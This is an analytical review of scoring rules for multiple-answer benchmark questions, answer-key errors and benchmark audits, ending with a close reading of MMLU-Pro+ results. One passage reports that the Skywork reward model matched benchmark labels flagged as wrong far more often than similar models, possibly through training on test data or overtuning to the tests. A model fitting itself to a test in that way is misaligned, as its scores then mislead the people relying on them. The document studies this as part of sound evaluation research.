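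Exact-match scoring didn't remove the advantage of giveaway wording. When a true-false question contained a clue, such as an absolute word or an unusually long correct statement, the odds of a perfect response were 2.3 times as high as for questions without one. Under several partial-credit rules, the odds of scoring at least 60% were 5.4 times as high, though that target allows one mistake. The clues may not explain all of the difference, because each group had only nine questions and the groups weren't matched by subject.

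Doğan and Karakaya (2025), in *The Comparison of Methods in Multiple Response Item Type Scoring*, examined reliability, the share of score variation that reflects stable differences between students instead of noise. They gave select-all-that-apply tests to eighth-grade students in Turkey, 263 in mathematics and 277 in Turkish, and scored each test by eight rules. Exact match gave the lowest average scores, 33% and 37%, compared with 64% and 73% for per-option accuracy.

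Exact match also had the lowest reliability on both tests, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.70 in Turkish. The most reliable rules reached 0.84 and 0.78. By the usual formula for the effect of test length, an exact-match test would need about 31% more questions in mathematics and 52% more in Turkish to be as reliable. Doğan and Karakaya found neither difference statistically significant, but their calculation treats the two sets of scores as coming from different students. They came from the same students, so the calculation may have missed a real difference.

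The results for individual questions fit the earlier arithmetic. Exact match discriminated slightly better than the other rules on easy questions, and per-option accuracy did so on questions of medium difficulty. On hard questions, the best rule gave credit for each correct selection but none at all if the student selected anything wrong. Benchmark questions are easy for the best language models, so the results give mild support to exact match. However, the differences were small, and the students as a group were far weaker than a set of models that all score above 90%.

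Schools haven't settled on a rule for scoring questions with several answers. Rössler, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, surveyed 27 of Germany's 30 dental schools. All of them scored single-answer questions as right or wrong, but for multiple-answer questions they used exact match, half points, a fraction of a point per option, and other methods. None of these methods resulted in negative marks, which German law doesn't allow.

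### Taking marks away for wrong answers

Negative marking is much older than the select-all-that-apply format. The standard version, called formula scoring, subtracts $1/(n-1)$ of a point for each wrong answer to a question with $n$ options and one correct answer, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace this rule to 1924 and list 21 rules for single-answer questions, most of which deduct marks for mistakes.

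They also calculated the score each rule would give someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest. With five options, the scores ranged from −60% to 92%. But when respondents answer every question, the expected score rises in a straight line with knowledge under all 21 rules. Models normally answer everything on an ordinary benchmark, so formula scoring would not change their ranking. It makes a difference only if a model can decline to answer and sometimes does.

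Medical students in the Netherlands do have that choice. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 298 students from four medical schools took two 100-question tests. Half took the first test with formula scoring and an "I don't know" option, and the second with number-right scoring, which just counts correct answers. The other half did the reverse.

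Number-right scoring was more reliable than formula scoring on both tests, at 0.80 against 0.73 on the first and 0.82 against 0.77 on the second. It also produced fewer faulty questions, with 6 on each test compared with 16 and 20 under formula scoring. A question was faulty if students who answered wrongly or declined to answer were at least as able as those who answered correctly.

Neither comparison is entirely even. Formula scoring adds a third kind of response, so a question can be classed as faulty in more ways. The researchers also removed the faulty questions before calculating reliability. If they removed from each version of the test only the questions found faulty in that version, the formula-scored versions ended up shorter, which would account for two or three hundredths of the difference in reliability but not the rest.

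Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues suggest that formula scoring partly measures willingness to take risks, since two students with the same knowledge may differ in how sure they want to be before answering. But they don't dismiss the rule, because doctors need to recognise what they don't know, and knowledge someone is unwilling to use may not be worth much. Earlier studies of reliability disagreed about which rule was better.

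Respondents to a select-all-that-apply question can leave any option unmarked, so negative marking affects even a model that always replies. Nursing exams have moved toward negative marking. The US National Council of State Boards of Nursing set out plans to replace right-or-wrong scoring with plus/minus scoring for some questions in its licensing exam (NCSBN, 2021). *Future Enhancement* (Williams and Betts, 2025) announced the same change for Canadian practical nurses from January 2026. In one of its examples, a candidate who selects two correct options and one incorrect one receives one point. Another candidate, who selects one correct option and two incorrect ones, receives zero rather than −1.

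They made the change because several possible scores per question carry more information than two, which reduces measurement error. This reasoning holds for a licensing exam, where many candidates are near the pass mark and make a mixture of mistakes. The gain is much smaller for models that are almost always right, as the calculation above shows.

### A partial-credit rule derived from axioms

Most of these rules are conventions that somebody found reasonable. In the *SIGCSE Bulletin* in 2006, the computer scientists Gudmund Frandsen and Michael Schwartzbach tried to derive a rule from principles. It applies to questions with exactly one correct answer, but it lets a student who can't decide tick several options and still earn some credit.

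*Multiple Choice Grading* (Larsen, 2016) sets out the derivation for computer science students. A question has $k$ options, and the student ticks $a$ of them. The score is $R(k,a)$ if the ticked options include the correct answer and $W(k,a)$ if they don't. Ticking nothing or everything scores zero, and ticking only the correct answer scores more than zero. Random ticking should score zero on average.

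The remaining axiom says that merging two questions into one shouldn't change the total score. One of Larsen's questions has three options and another asks whether 42 is prime. Combining them gives a question with six options, each a pair of answers. A student who has narrowed the first question to two options and the second to one has narrowed the combined question to two out of six. The knowledge is the same, so the credit should be too:

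$$R(k_1k_2,\,a_1a_2) = R(k_1,a_1) + R(k_2,a_2).$$

The function has to turn multiplication into addition, and among continuous functions only logarithms do that. Because ticking everything must score zero, the result is

$$R(k,a) = \log\frac{k}{a}.$$

Random ticking includes the correct answer with probability $a/k$. For the average to be zero, the score for missing it must be

$$W(k,a) = -\frac{a}{k-a}\,\log\frac{k}{a}.$$

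With four options and a maximum score of 1, the rule gives these results.

| Options ticked | Correct answer included | Correct answer missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.21 | −0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | |

A student who ticks one option gets the same marks as under formula scoring. A student who narrows four options to two gets half the credit, because narrowing four options to one takes two halvings and the student has made one of them.

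This rule is one of several that allow for partial knowledge, so BRICS, the Danish computer science centre behind the exam software *Multiple Choice Tool*, goes too far in calling it the "first (and only) mathematically correct scoring strategy" that does so. Danvy and Rasmussen (2016), in *Singular Choices for Multiple Choice*, draw on ten years of first-year exams scored this way and show that equally sensible axioms lead to other rules. Ticking everything, for example, could count as worse than ticking nothing, since it shows that the student can't rule out even one option. Zapechelnyuk, in *An axiomatization of multiple-choice test scoring*, derives a simpler rule from different axioms. It has no negative scores, and ticking $k$ options earns $1/k$ of the marks if the correct one is among them.

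The rule also gives more weight to questions with more options, however important their content is. The maximum score for a question with $k$ options is $\log k$, so a question with eight options counts for one and a half times as much as one with four. Danvy and Rasmussen had to explain this to their students, and they propose versions that give questions equal weight.

A more serious limitation is that the derivation doesn't cover questions with several correct options. Danvy and Rasmussen found no natural way to include them, and suggest repeating the question with one correct answer each time. Another approach is to treat each option as a separate true-or-false question. With two possible answers, the rule gives +1 for a correct judgement, −1 for a wrong one and zero if the respondent doesn't commit. If the respondent judges every option, the total is per-option accuracy on a different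 scale. Under this treatment the axioms favour per-option accuracy over exact match, but they also assume that the separate questions are independent, which is often untrue of options that share a question.

### Which rule suits which purpose

Accuracy on single-answer questions is easy to understand, and exact match keeps most of that advantage. An exact-match score of 82% means the model got 82% of the questions completely right. An average Jaccard index of 0.82 is harder to interpret, because it could come from many small mistakes or a few complete failures.

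But an exact-match score can't be compared directly with an older accuracy score. The model that judges 98% of options correctly scores 90.4% when there are five options per question and 81.7% when there are ten, though its accuracy on each option is the same. A fall from 95% on an old benchmark to 60% on a new one is therefore a poor measure of how much harder the subject matter is. Partial credit doesn't make the scores comparable either, because its chance floors are so different. When a question has one correct answer and the model selects one option, all six rules except per-option accuracy give the same score as ordinary accuracy. Per-option accuracy gives a wrong choice some credit for the other wrong options left unmarked.

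Exact match suits tasks in which an incomplete answer fails. If a system has to choose every setting needed to secure a server, one omission can leave the server open to attack, so partial credit would be misleading. Exact match is also a reasonable main score for comparing very strong models, because it loses little information about them and is more reliable when mistakes cluster. Its drawback is that a single wrong judgement fails the whole question, even when the error is in the answer key and the model knows the whole subject.

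Per-option accuracy is better for comparing weaker or more varied groups of models, and for finding out which facts a model gets wrong. It uses the most information from the responses when mistakes are independent. It needs roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect options, because otherwise a model can score well by selecting nothing or everything. The best models also all score near 100%, which makes the differences between them easy to overlook, though no harder to detect statistically.

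Precision and recall are most useful together, because they show whether a model selects too many answers or too few. A model that screens patients' records for possible drug interactions needs high recall, since a pharmacist can dismiss false alarms but won't see the interactions the model missed. A model that tells the public which treatments work needs high precision. Exact match alone can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the correct answers from one that is cautious about selecting them, as with the two Claude models in Xu and colleagues' test.

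The Jaccard index is a compromise for tasks with many wrong options that are easy to reject, such as choosing a few keywords from a long list. On these tasks, even a model that selected nothing would have a per-option accuracy close to 100%. The Jaccard index still gives some credit for selecting every option, so it only partly addresses overconfident selection.

Negative marking is the most direct way to discourage wrong selections when they do more harm than omissions. The penalty should reflect that harm, and the prompt has to state it because the best selection depends on it. If a correct selection earns one point and an incorrect one loses one, a model should select any option to which it assigns a probability above one-half. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to two-thirds. A model that hasn't been told the rule can lose marks simply by using the wrong threshold.

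Testers can report scores under more than one rule, since every score in this section is calculated from the same record of which options the model selected. Publishing those selections takes almost no extra work and would let readers recalculate the scores, check whether mistakes cluster, and see whether the ranking changes with the rule.

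## Errors in the answer key

Every scoring rule compares a model's answers with a key, and some answers in the key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly loses marks where the key is wrong, so it can't reach 100%.

### The limit for a perfect model

Suppose that a share $e$ of a test's keys are wrong. A model gives the keyed answer on a share $p$ of the soundly keyed questions and on a share $q$ of the others. Its score is

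$$(1-e)\,p + e\,q.$$

If a fraction $e$ of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores $1-e$. Any model that scores higher must match some of the wrong keys. Even below that limit, matching wrong keys can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. For example, if 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that gets 98% of the correctly keyed questions right and never matches a wrong key scores 93.1%. A model that gets only 96% of those questions right but matches half of the wrong keys scores 93.7%.

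In a post on an NYU blog, one of GPQA's creators agrees that above the limit, models improve mainly by predicting question writers' mistakes. Experts' answers matched the key on only 65% of all the questions collected for GPQA. In a quarter of the mismatches, the expert admitted a slip, and counting those as matches raises the figure to 74%. The Diamond set keeps only questions that passed the experts' check, so according to the post, its share of sound questions is between 74% and 100%, probably near the top of that range. Even a few wrong answers in the key would matter now, because the gaps between the top three models on Vals AI's list are only half a question and one question.

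At least one model agrees with wrong labels unusually often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined reward models, which judge other models' replies. On preference tests, where the task is to pick the better reply, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the labels that the audit had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The Skywork model may have seen the test data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to those tests. On factual multiple-choice questions, reward models did not show this tendency.

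### Error rates in existing tests

The most recent audits date from November 2026. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit of 69,168 items from 15 benchmark sets. Judges reviewed every item that at least one of the strongest models got wrong, and the audit removed 5.3% of the items. The removal rate ranged from 0.6% on a culture test to 18.2% on a medical one. Of the issues found, 12% were questions with several correct options and 9% were questions with none. This method can't find an error in the key when all the strongest models gave the same wrong answer as the key, because judges didn't review those items.

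*From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 612 medical questions, mostly ones that the leading models disagreed on or that all 12 models missed. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, still rejected 125 keys. Because the sample concentrates on suspicious questions, this doesn't give an error rate for the whole test. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and left the order unchanged, except for breaking one tie. Clinicians have not yet confirmed the model's verdicts.

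Humanity's Last Exam, which has free-answer questions as well as multiple-choice ones, did much worse when reviewed. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted only 668 of the exam's 2,500 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Some of the revised items had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scoring. On the text-only questions, the revisions raised models' scores by 8 to 12 points without changing their order. However, the reviewers had used models' answers as part of their evidence, so some of the rise may come from changing keys to match answers that models already gave.

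In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed from the original MMLU. They estimate that 6.49% of questions in the whole test contain errors, a figure cited in *Jais 3*. If a perfect model lost a mark on each of those questions, it would score about 93.5%.

### One key, ten judgements

The key to a select-all-that-apply question has to be right about every option. If its writer misjudges each of $k$ options with probability $\varepsilon$, and the mistakes are independent, the expected share of questions with a fully correct key is $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. Under exact-match scoring, this is also the expected score of a model that answers every question correctly.

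| Error rate per option | 4 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| 2% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| 5% | 81.5% | 77.4% | 59.9% |

To get 98% of ten-option keys wholly right, the writer can misjudge only one option in 500, though more mistakes are tolerable if they cluster in the same questions. Partial credit also reduces the effect of key errors on scores, since a perfect model would still score 98% on per-option accuracy if the key were wrong on 2% of options.

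Careless mistakes do less harm in single-answer questions because the key only has to identify the best option. A GPQA question about quantum computing contained a wrong formula, but a physicist told its creators that the intended option was still recognisable. In a select-all version, the physicist would have had to guess whether the writer counted each option as true despite the error.

Errors in the answer key don't necessarily change a ranking. Suppose the two models from the scoring section, which judge 98% and 99% of options correctly, answer 500 ten-option questions. If the key is wrong about 2% of options, their exact-match scores fall from 81.7% and 90.4% to about 67% and 74%. The gap shrinks from 8.7 points to 7.0, but in a question-by-question comparison it only falls from 4.0 standard errors to 3.5, because both models fail the same faulty questions. If the weaker model shared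 half of the key writer's mistakes, however, it would match the stronger model's score of about 74%.

### Options that are neither right nor wrong

Some keys are disputable rather than wrong, often because a statement is true on one reading and false on another. One item in Humanity's Last Exam was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because the two computations can differ slightly on real hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is what the algorithm implies in theory, though an engineer might still defend the original answer.

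*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where many keys are calculated as if percentage growth or depreciation were linear. If a car loses 10% of its value each year, the linear calculation gives a 30% loss after three years, while compounding gives 27.1%.

An option can also be correct but incomplete. If a single-answer question asks for the solution of $x^2 = 4$, "$x = 2$ or $x = -2$" is clearly a better answer than "$x = 2$". In a select-all question, a careful respondent could mark both, because 2 is a solution, or could reject "$x = 2$" because it omits $-2$. The respondent has to guess which policy the key follows.

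The same problem arises with questions like NBME's about five possible diagnoses, where experts agree on the best answer but may disagree on which others are acceptable. The medical audit had a separate rating for keys that were correct but had an equally defensible alternative. If experts split evenly over whether such an option counts in a select-all question, even a perfect model has a 50% chance of matching the key. If a fifth of the questions had one such option, the highest expected score under exact match would fall by ten percentage points.

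### Grading benchmarks by the rules for exams

*BenchMarker*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, applies the standards of exam writers to multiple-choice benchmarks and checks for three kinds of flaw. It searches the web for each question and answer, and a model reads the results to find items that are already online. It tests for shortcuts by having three models answer from the options alone and try to reconstruct the question. An item counts as having a shortcut if they choose the correct answer but reconstruct the wrong question. A model also checks each item for writing errors against 19 rules from education research, one at a time, with a definition and six examples for each rule. The rules include having one right answer, plausible distractors and clear language.

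The researchers validated these checks on 8,042 human judgements, 4,123 of which came from an earlier study of university exams. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the best models and the human judges was 0.61 for shortcuts, 0.44 for online items and 0.53 for writing errors in benchmarks. Agreement on the university exams was 0.33. Flaws were rare there, and a judge that never reported any would have been right more often than the best model. The results are therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular question is flawed.

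The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. In seven, at least 90% of the items broke two or more rules, which exam researchers consider unacceptable. Benchmarks built from student exams did better, with 25% to 64% of items breaking two or more rules.

Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. The errors may not explain the whole gap, since the flawed items may also have been harder for other reasons. Removing the flawed items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the order less. Removing items with shortcuts, or items that were already online, didn't change the order.

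### Repairs that create extra correct answers

*BenchMarker* also compared benchmarks with their revised versions. The wrong options that a model wrote for MMLU-Pro made the test harder, but the share of items flagged for having more than one correct answer rose from 10% in MMLU to 22%, and the share with implausible wrong options rose from 7% to 17%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key says "zero", but one of the new options, "does not change", means the same thing.

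If the automated judges' flags were all right, a perfect model that chose evenly between two correct answers would score about 89% on MMLU-Pro. The best recorded score is 89.8%. The match may be a coincidence, since the judges make many mistakes, but it is a reason to doubt that the last ten points measure knowledge.

Other repairs had mixed results too. GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, cut the share of items with several correct answers from 18% to 4% but raised the share with grammatical mismatches from 68% to 79%. Three models that were asked to fix flawed TruthfulQA items introduced a new error into 56% to 68% of them.

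*Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) shows how much extra options can lower a score. Bayram expanded 12,000 questions from five options to ten, using a model to select the additional options from other questions on the same subject. GPT-6 Astra answered 981 questions in both forms, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. Of the 115 questions it got right with five options but wrong with ten, it chose a borrowed option on 102.

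Many of those choices may have been correct. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on questions flagged as negative, such as "which of these is not...", and by 5.9 points on the others. An option borrowed from elsewhere is often a correct answer to a negative question. Two sets of review records list 47 and 31 of 200 checked questions as having more than one correct answer, though 25 of the 31 remained unresolved. The order of the options also changed, so the extra correct answers may not explain the whole drop. Bayram doesn't recommend the test for ranking models.

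### An audit from models' probabilities

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, looked for weak questions in the probabilities that three small models assigned to the options. They took 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks and plotted every item by two numbers. One is the probability of the model's chosen option. The other measures how evenly the model spreads the remaining probability over the other options:

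$$H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 (k-1)},$$

where $k$ is the number of options and the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the unchosen ones, rescaled to add up to 1. If they are equal, $H$ is 1. If one rival has all the remaining probability, $H$ is 0.

The average distance between the points measures how varied a benchmark's items are for these models. It was lowest for ARC, at 0.404, and highest for MMLU, at 0.479. But the models hardly agreed on which items had a high $H$, so $H$ can't be used to identify faulty questions.

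Song and Park replaced all the distractors with city names, which should make the right answer obvious. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%. They reviewed 30 questions that models still got wrong. In 21, the replacement itself had caused the problem, for example because a city name was also a correct answer to a "which of these is not" question. Of the other nine, three had wrong keys, four were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, one had a key that didn't fit the question's scope, and one contained fractions that software had turned into dates.

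Replacing the distractors with city names finds few of the known faults. Human experts had already reviewed 373 of the MMLU items and found nine flawed. The method found two of the nine, with no false alarms. With an added model that screened for unclear questions and options, it found four, with seven false alarms. The method also can't reveal an unintended second correct option, the fault that matters most when several answers may be correct, because it deletes that option along with the other distractors.

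### Better keys and their cost

The most direct remedy is to have more than one expert check each question. *UrduMMLU* (2026) had two people with knowledge of the subject answer each of 17,565 exam questions that came without answer keys. It kept only the 14,459 questions (82%) on which both chose the same answer without reservations.

Errors are easier to remove from the key of a multi-answer question, because a test writer can drop a disputed option and keep the question. If two experts each misjudge 2% of options independently, they will disagree about 3.9% of options and make the same mistake on 0.04%. Dropping the disputed options would leave about 99.6% of ten-option keys wholly right, compared with 82% for a single expert, though a third of the questions would lose at least one option. Real experts share misconceptions, so the gain would be smaller. Dropping disputed options may also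 remove the hardest ones, which are the most useful for testing the best models.

GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, according to the post by its creator, with experts earning almost $100 an hour and spending about two hours on each question. For Humanity's Last Exam, two teams independently proposed repairs and other experts chose between them, but more than a quarter of the items remained unsettled.

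Models can reduce the work of checking answer keys by picking out suspicious questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed the questions that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high school statistics exam. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), automated checks flagged 462 questions for review by experts, who corrected 112, including 12 multiple-choice keys.

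Land and Bikel turned the same idea into a statistical test. They added a ceiling $d$ to the item response formula:

$$P = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

For each item, one study tested whether $d = 1$ or $d = 0$ better fits the answers of 114 models. With $d = 0$, stronger models are less likely to give the keyed answer, which suggests that the key is wrong and not just that the item is difficult. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, judging by a consensus of strong models. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did almost as well, at 91.5%. Neither method can catch an error in the key that the strongest models also make. Multi-answer tests would need the check for every option.

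Test makers can also estimate how many keys are wrong by checking only a sample. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) used about 1,400 checks to estimate an 8% error rate to within two percentage points in a set of 30,908 labelled images. Its method lets the auditor stop at any time. If the sample size is fixed in advance, the usual formula gives about 700 checks for the same precision.

An estimate of label accuracy lets a test maker publish the highest attainable score alongside the results. *TamilEOT* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when a caller has finished speaking, does this. Its labels were 99.3% accurate where two independent sources agreed and 93.5% where they didn't, for a weighted average of 97.1%. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors weren't yet limiting its score. One listener judged the 197 clips behind the estimate and turned out to be wrong about three.

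## MMLU-Pro+: pairs of correct answers added to an existing test

MMLU-Pro+, released in 2024, was the first direct test of whether questions with several correct answers help to distinguish between language models. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues at the software company Autodesk created it by modifying the ten-option test MMLU-Pro, and presented it at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. All six have long been superseded, so the results are now useful only as evidence about the format. The design suits that purpose because it compares the same models on two versions of largely the same questions.

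### True, half-true and false pairs

MMLU-Pro+ adds an option of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to about two-thirds of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. Whether this option is the right answer depends on how X and Y were chosen.

| Type of question | Number | What X and Y are | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | 3,718 | The original correct answer and a new correct one | The pair |
| Half-true pair | 2,124 | The original correct answer and a wrong option | The original answer |
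| False pair | 2,029 | Two wrong options | The original answer |
| Unchanged | 4,161 | No pair | The original answer |

GPT-4o wrote the new correct answers. For mathematical questions, it had to rewrite a number or equation in another form. For other questions, it could find a different correct answer or restate the original one in a more complex way. MMLU-Pro+ took the wrong options in the other pairs at random from MMLU-Pro.

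MMLU-Pro+ adds options that combine two answers, such as "Both X and Y are correct", but the model still picks one letter. Only 31% of the questions have a second correct answer, and that answer may be the first one in a different form. On these questions, a model that picks only the original correct answer gets the point in MMLU-Pro but not in MMLU-Pro+, although that answer is still correct.

### Nine, or 36 divided by four

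One of the two published examples is the question "What number multiplied by 4 equals 36?" The original options include 9, and the new ones are "36/4" and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the "both" option. Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen chose 9 and got no credit.

All of these models very likely knew that 36/4 is 9. The second answer requires no further knowledge, since it is the same number and only rearranges the question. To score the point, a model had to keep reading after it found 9, then decide that the pair was a better answer than either half. If the pair is correct, both halves are correct too, so the question has three true options and the respondent must infer that the answer key accepts only the most inclusive one. The example does suggest that four models lacked the good habit of reading every option before answering, but a careful person who reads all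 twelve might still answer 9.

The other example asks for the disadvantage of grid search, which tunes a machine-learning model by trying every combination of listed settings. The order of the options suggests that the original answer was "reasonably slow for multiple linear regression" and that GPT-4o added "computationally expensive for large datasets". Claude again chose both answers, while the other four models chose only the new one.

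This question requires some knowledge of the subject, but both answers describe much the same disadvantage, the new one is more general, and the question asks for "the disadvantage" in the singular. Four models lost a point for choosing what is arguably the best single answer. Someone could also defend another option, that grid search isn't suitable for datasets with many features, on the same grounds, because extra features make each trial slower.

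### Scores before and after

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report each model's average accuracy over 14 subjects and its drop from MMLU-Pro. Adding the two gives the model's original MMLU-Pro score. The table shows five of the six models and omits o1-preview, because a problem in its figures needs separate treatment.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reconstructed | Drop (points) | MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|---|
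| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 8.5 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 14.3 | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 9.5 | 62.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.0% | 10.2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 65.1% | 11.9 | 53.2% |

For these five models, MMLU-Pro+ does discriminate better than MMLU-Pro, as claimed. The range from best to worst grows from 11.3 points to 14.7, and the gap between the top two grows from 1.5 points to 5.3. Sampling error hardly changes because both tests have the same number of questions, so by the simple formula the gap between the top two grows from about 2.7 standard errors to 8.6, and the range from 19 to 24. The order stays the same except that Llama overtakes GPT-4o.

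Some of this could come from differences in how the researchers ran the two tests. GPT-4o's reconstructed score of 74.9% is 2.3 points higher than the 72.6% in the MMLU-Pro paper. A newer version of the model, a different prompt or the equal weighting of subjects might explain that. A change of prompt alone can move an MMLU-Pro score by about two points, which is enough to erase the original 1.5-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o.

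All five models were least accurate on true pairs, and GPT-4o and Gemini were most accurate on half-true ones. A third of the questions didn't change, so average drops of 8.5 to 14.3 points imply that the models lost roughly 13 to 22 points on the rest.

### The missing score for o1-preview

o1-preview led in most subjects, which makes it the most important model for a claim about separating the strongest ones. Its published average drop is 7.5 points, smaller than that of any other model. But in 13 of the 14 subjects, its drops average 13.3 points.

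The discrepancy comes from computer science. The table lists a score of 67.9% there and a change of exactly 67.9 points, as if o1-preview had scored zero on the original questions. That looks like a missing MMLU-Pro score. The drops in the other 13 subjects add up to 173.4 points, and counting the computer science entry as a gain gives the published average:

$$\frac{173.4 - 67.9}{14} \approx 7.5.$$

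The other five models lost between 13.9 and 23.6 points in computer science. If o1-preview's loss was in the same range, its true average drop was between 13.4 and 14.1 points.

Whether MMLU-Pro+ separated the leading models better or worse than MMLU-Pro did depends on which of these figures is used. The gap between two models changes by the difference between their drops in score.

| o1-preview's average drop | Change in its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Change in its lead over Qwen2 72B |
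|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points, as published | 1.0 point wider | 4.4 points wider |
| 13.4 to 14.1 points, as corrected | 4.9 to 5.6 points narrower | 1.5 to 2.2 points narrower |

If o1-preview had the highest average, as its lead in most subjects suggests, both the gap at the top and the whole range grew according to the published figure but shrank according to the corrected one.

The corrected figure is far more likely to be right. The arithmetic supports it, and o1-preview's accuracy fell further than Claude's on true, half-true and false pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a smaller average drop. The latest version of the paper, from October 15, 2024, doesn't correct the entry.

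If MMLU-Pro+ measures an ability that MMLU-Pro missed, and o1-preview is less good at it, then o1-preview's lead should shrink. A smaller lead therefore isn't necessarily a fault in the test. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues make a similar point when they write that o1-preview's "dominance diminishes" once anchoring and higher-order reasoning are taken into account. But if the case for the test is that it measures a different ability, we need some reason to think that ability is worth measuring.

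### Where the wider gaps come from

The drops by subject suggest what that ability might be. Across the five models with complete figures, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 19 points in business, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. The average drop in every other subject was about 11 points or less, and in law most models' scores barely changed.

The gaps between models follow the same pattern. Claude's lead over GPT-4o grew by 5.8 points overall, but by 12.5 points in six technical subjects (the five above plus engineering) and only 0.8 in the other eight. Its lead over Qwen grew by 6.9 points in the technical subjects and 0.9 in the others. Llama's score fell slightly less than Claude's in the non-technical subjects.

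Technical questions often have a number or formula as their answer, and for those GPT-4o was instructed to write the same answer in another form. A model that works out 9, sees 9 in the list and stops will fail the question even if it is good at mathematics. The wider gaps may therefore mostly reflect what models do after they have found the answer. The paper doesn't give accuracy on each type of pair by subject, so false and half-true pairs could also explain some of the difference. Still, there is little sign of better separation in history, health or psychology, where a second correct answer is more likely to be a second fact.

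### Counting the answers that stay the same

The researchers introduced two measures to show why models fail. The shortcut selection ratio applies to the true pairs and has two parts:

$$\text{SSR}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{N_{\text{stayed wrong}}}{N_{\text{true pairs}}}, \qquad \text{SSR}_{\text{partial}} = \frac{N_{\text{stayed partial}}}{N_{\text{true pairs}}}.$$

The left-hand ratio uses the number of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in both tests. The right-hand ratio uses the number on which it kept the original correct answer instead of choosing the pair. GPT-4o and Qwen had higher ratios than Gemini, Claude and Llama, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues interpret as a stronger tendency to anchor on an answer.

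"Stayed" is misleading if the models took the two tests separately, as is usual with benchmarks, because a model then has no access to its earlier choice. If it wrongly chooses 9 both times, the same underlying error may have led to both answers.

The ratios also depend on the model's original accuracy, because both divide by all the true pairs. Suppose two models each repeat 30% of their original answers, right or wrong. If one originally answered 80% of the questions correctly, its ratios are 6% for wrong answers and 24% for partial ones. If the other answered 50% correctly, both of its ratios are 15%. Although they repeat answers at the same rate, the first model appears more likely to repeat partial answers and the second more likely to repeat wrong ones. Dividing each count by the number of answers the model could have repeated would remove this effect.

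Some failures don't appear in either ratio. In the grid search example, four models moved to the new correct option instead of choosing the pair. Like a model that picks only the old correct option, they chose just one of the two correct options, but they didn't stay with the old option.

### Telling true pairs from false ones

The correct pair identification ratio compares how often a model picks a pair when it is right and when it is wrong:

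$$\text{CPI} = \frac{N_{\text{true pairs chosen}}}{N_{\text{half-true pairs chosen}} + N_{\text{false pairs chosen}}}.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ratio, 10.26, and Llama the lowest, 2.80. Claude identified about ten true pairs for each misleading pair it wrongly accepted, while Llama identified fewer than three. The accuracy scores don't reflect this difference in behaviour, since Llama had the second-highest accuracy of the five models in the table above.

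A model can also get a high ratio by picking very few pairs. A model that picked only 200 of the 3,718 true pairs and 10 misleading ones would have a ratio of 20, almost twice Claude's, while missing 95% of the true pairs. A model that picked no misleading pairs would have no defined ratio. The ratio also depends on the mix of questions, because a test with twice as many misleading pairs would halve every model's ratio even if the models behaved the same way.

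Like precision and recall, each ratio can miss a failure that the other detects. A model that picked the pair every time it appeared would have a shortcut selection ratio of zero, the best possible, but a correct pair identification ratio of about 0.9, far below Llama's. Llama's results are somewhat similar, in that it repeated few answers and chose many misleading pairs. It may have been more likely than the other models to accept that two answers were both correct. Separate figures for the shares of true pairs and misleading pairs that each model chose would show this more clearly than either ratio.

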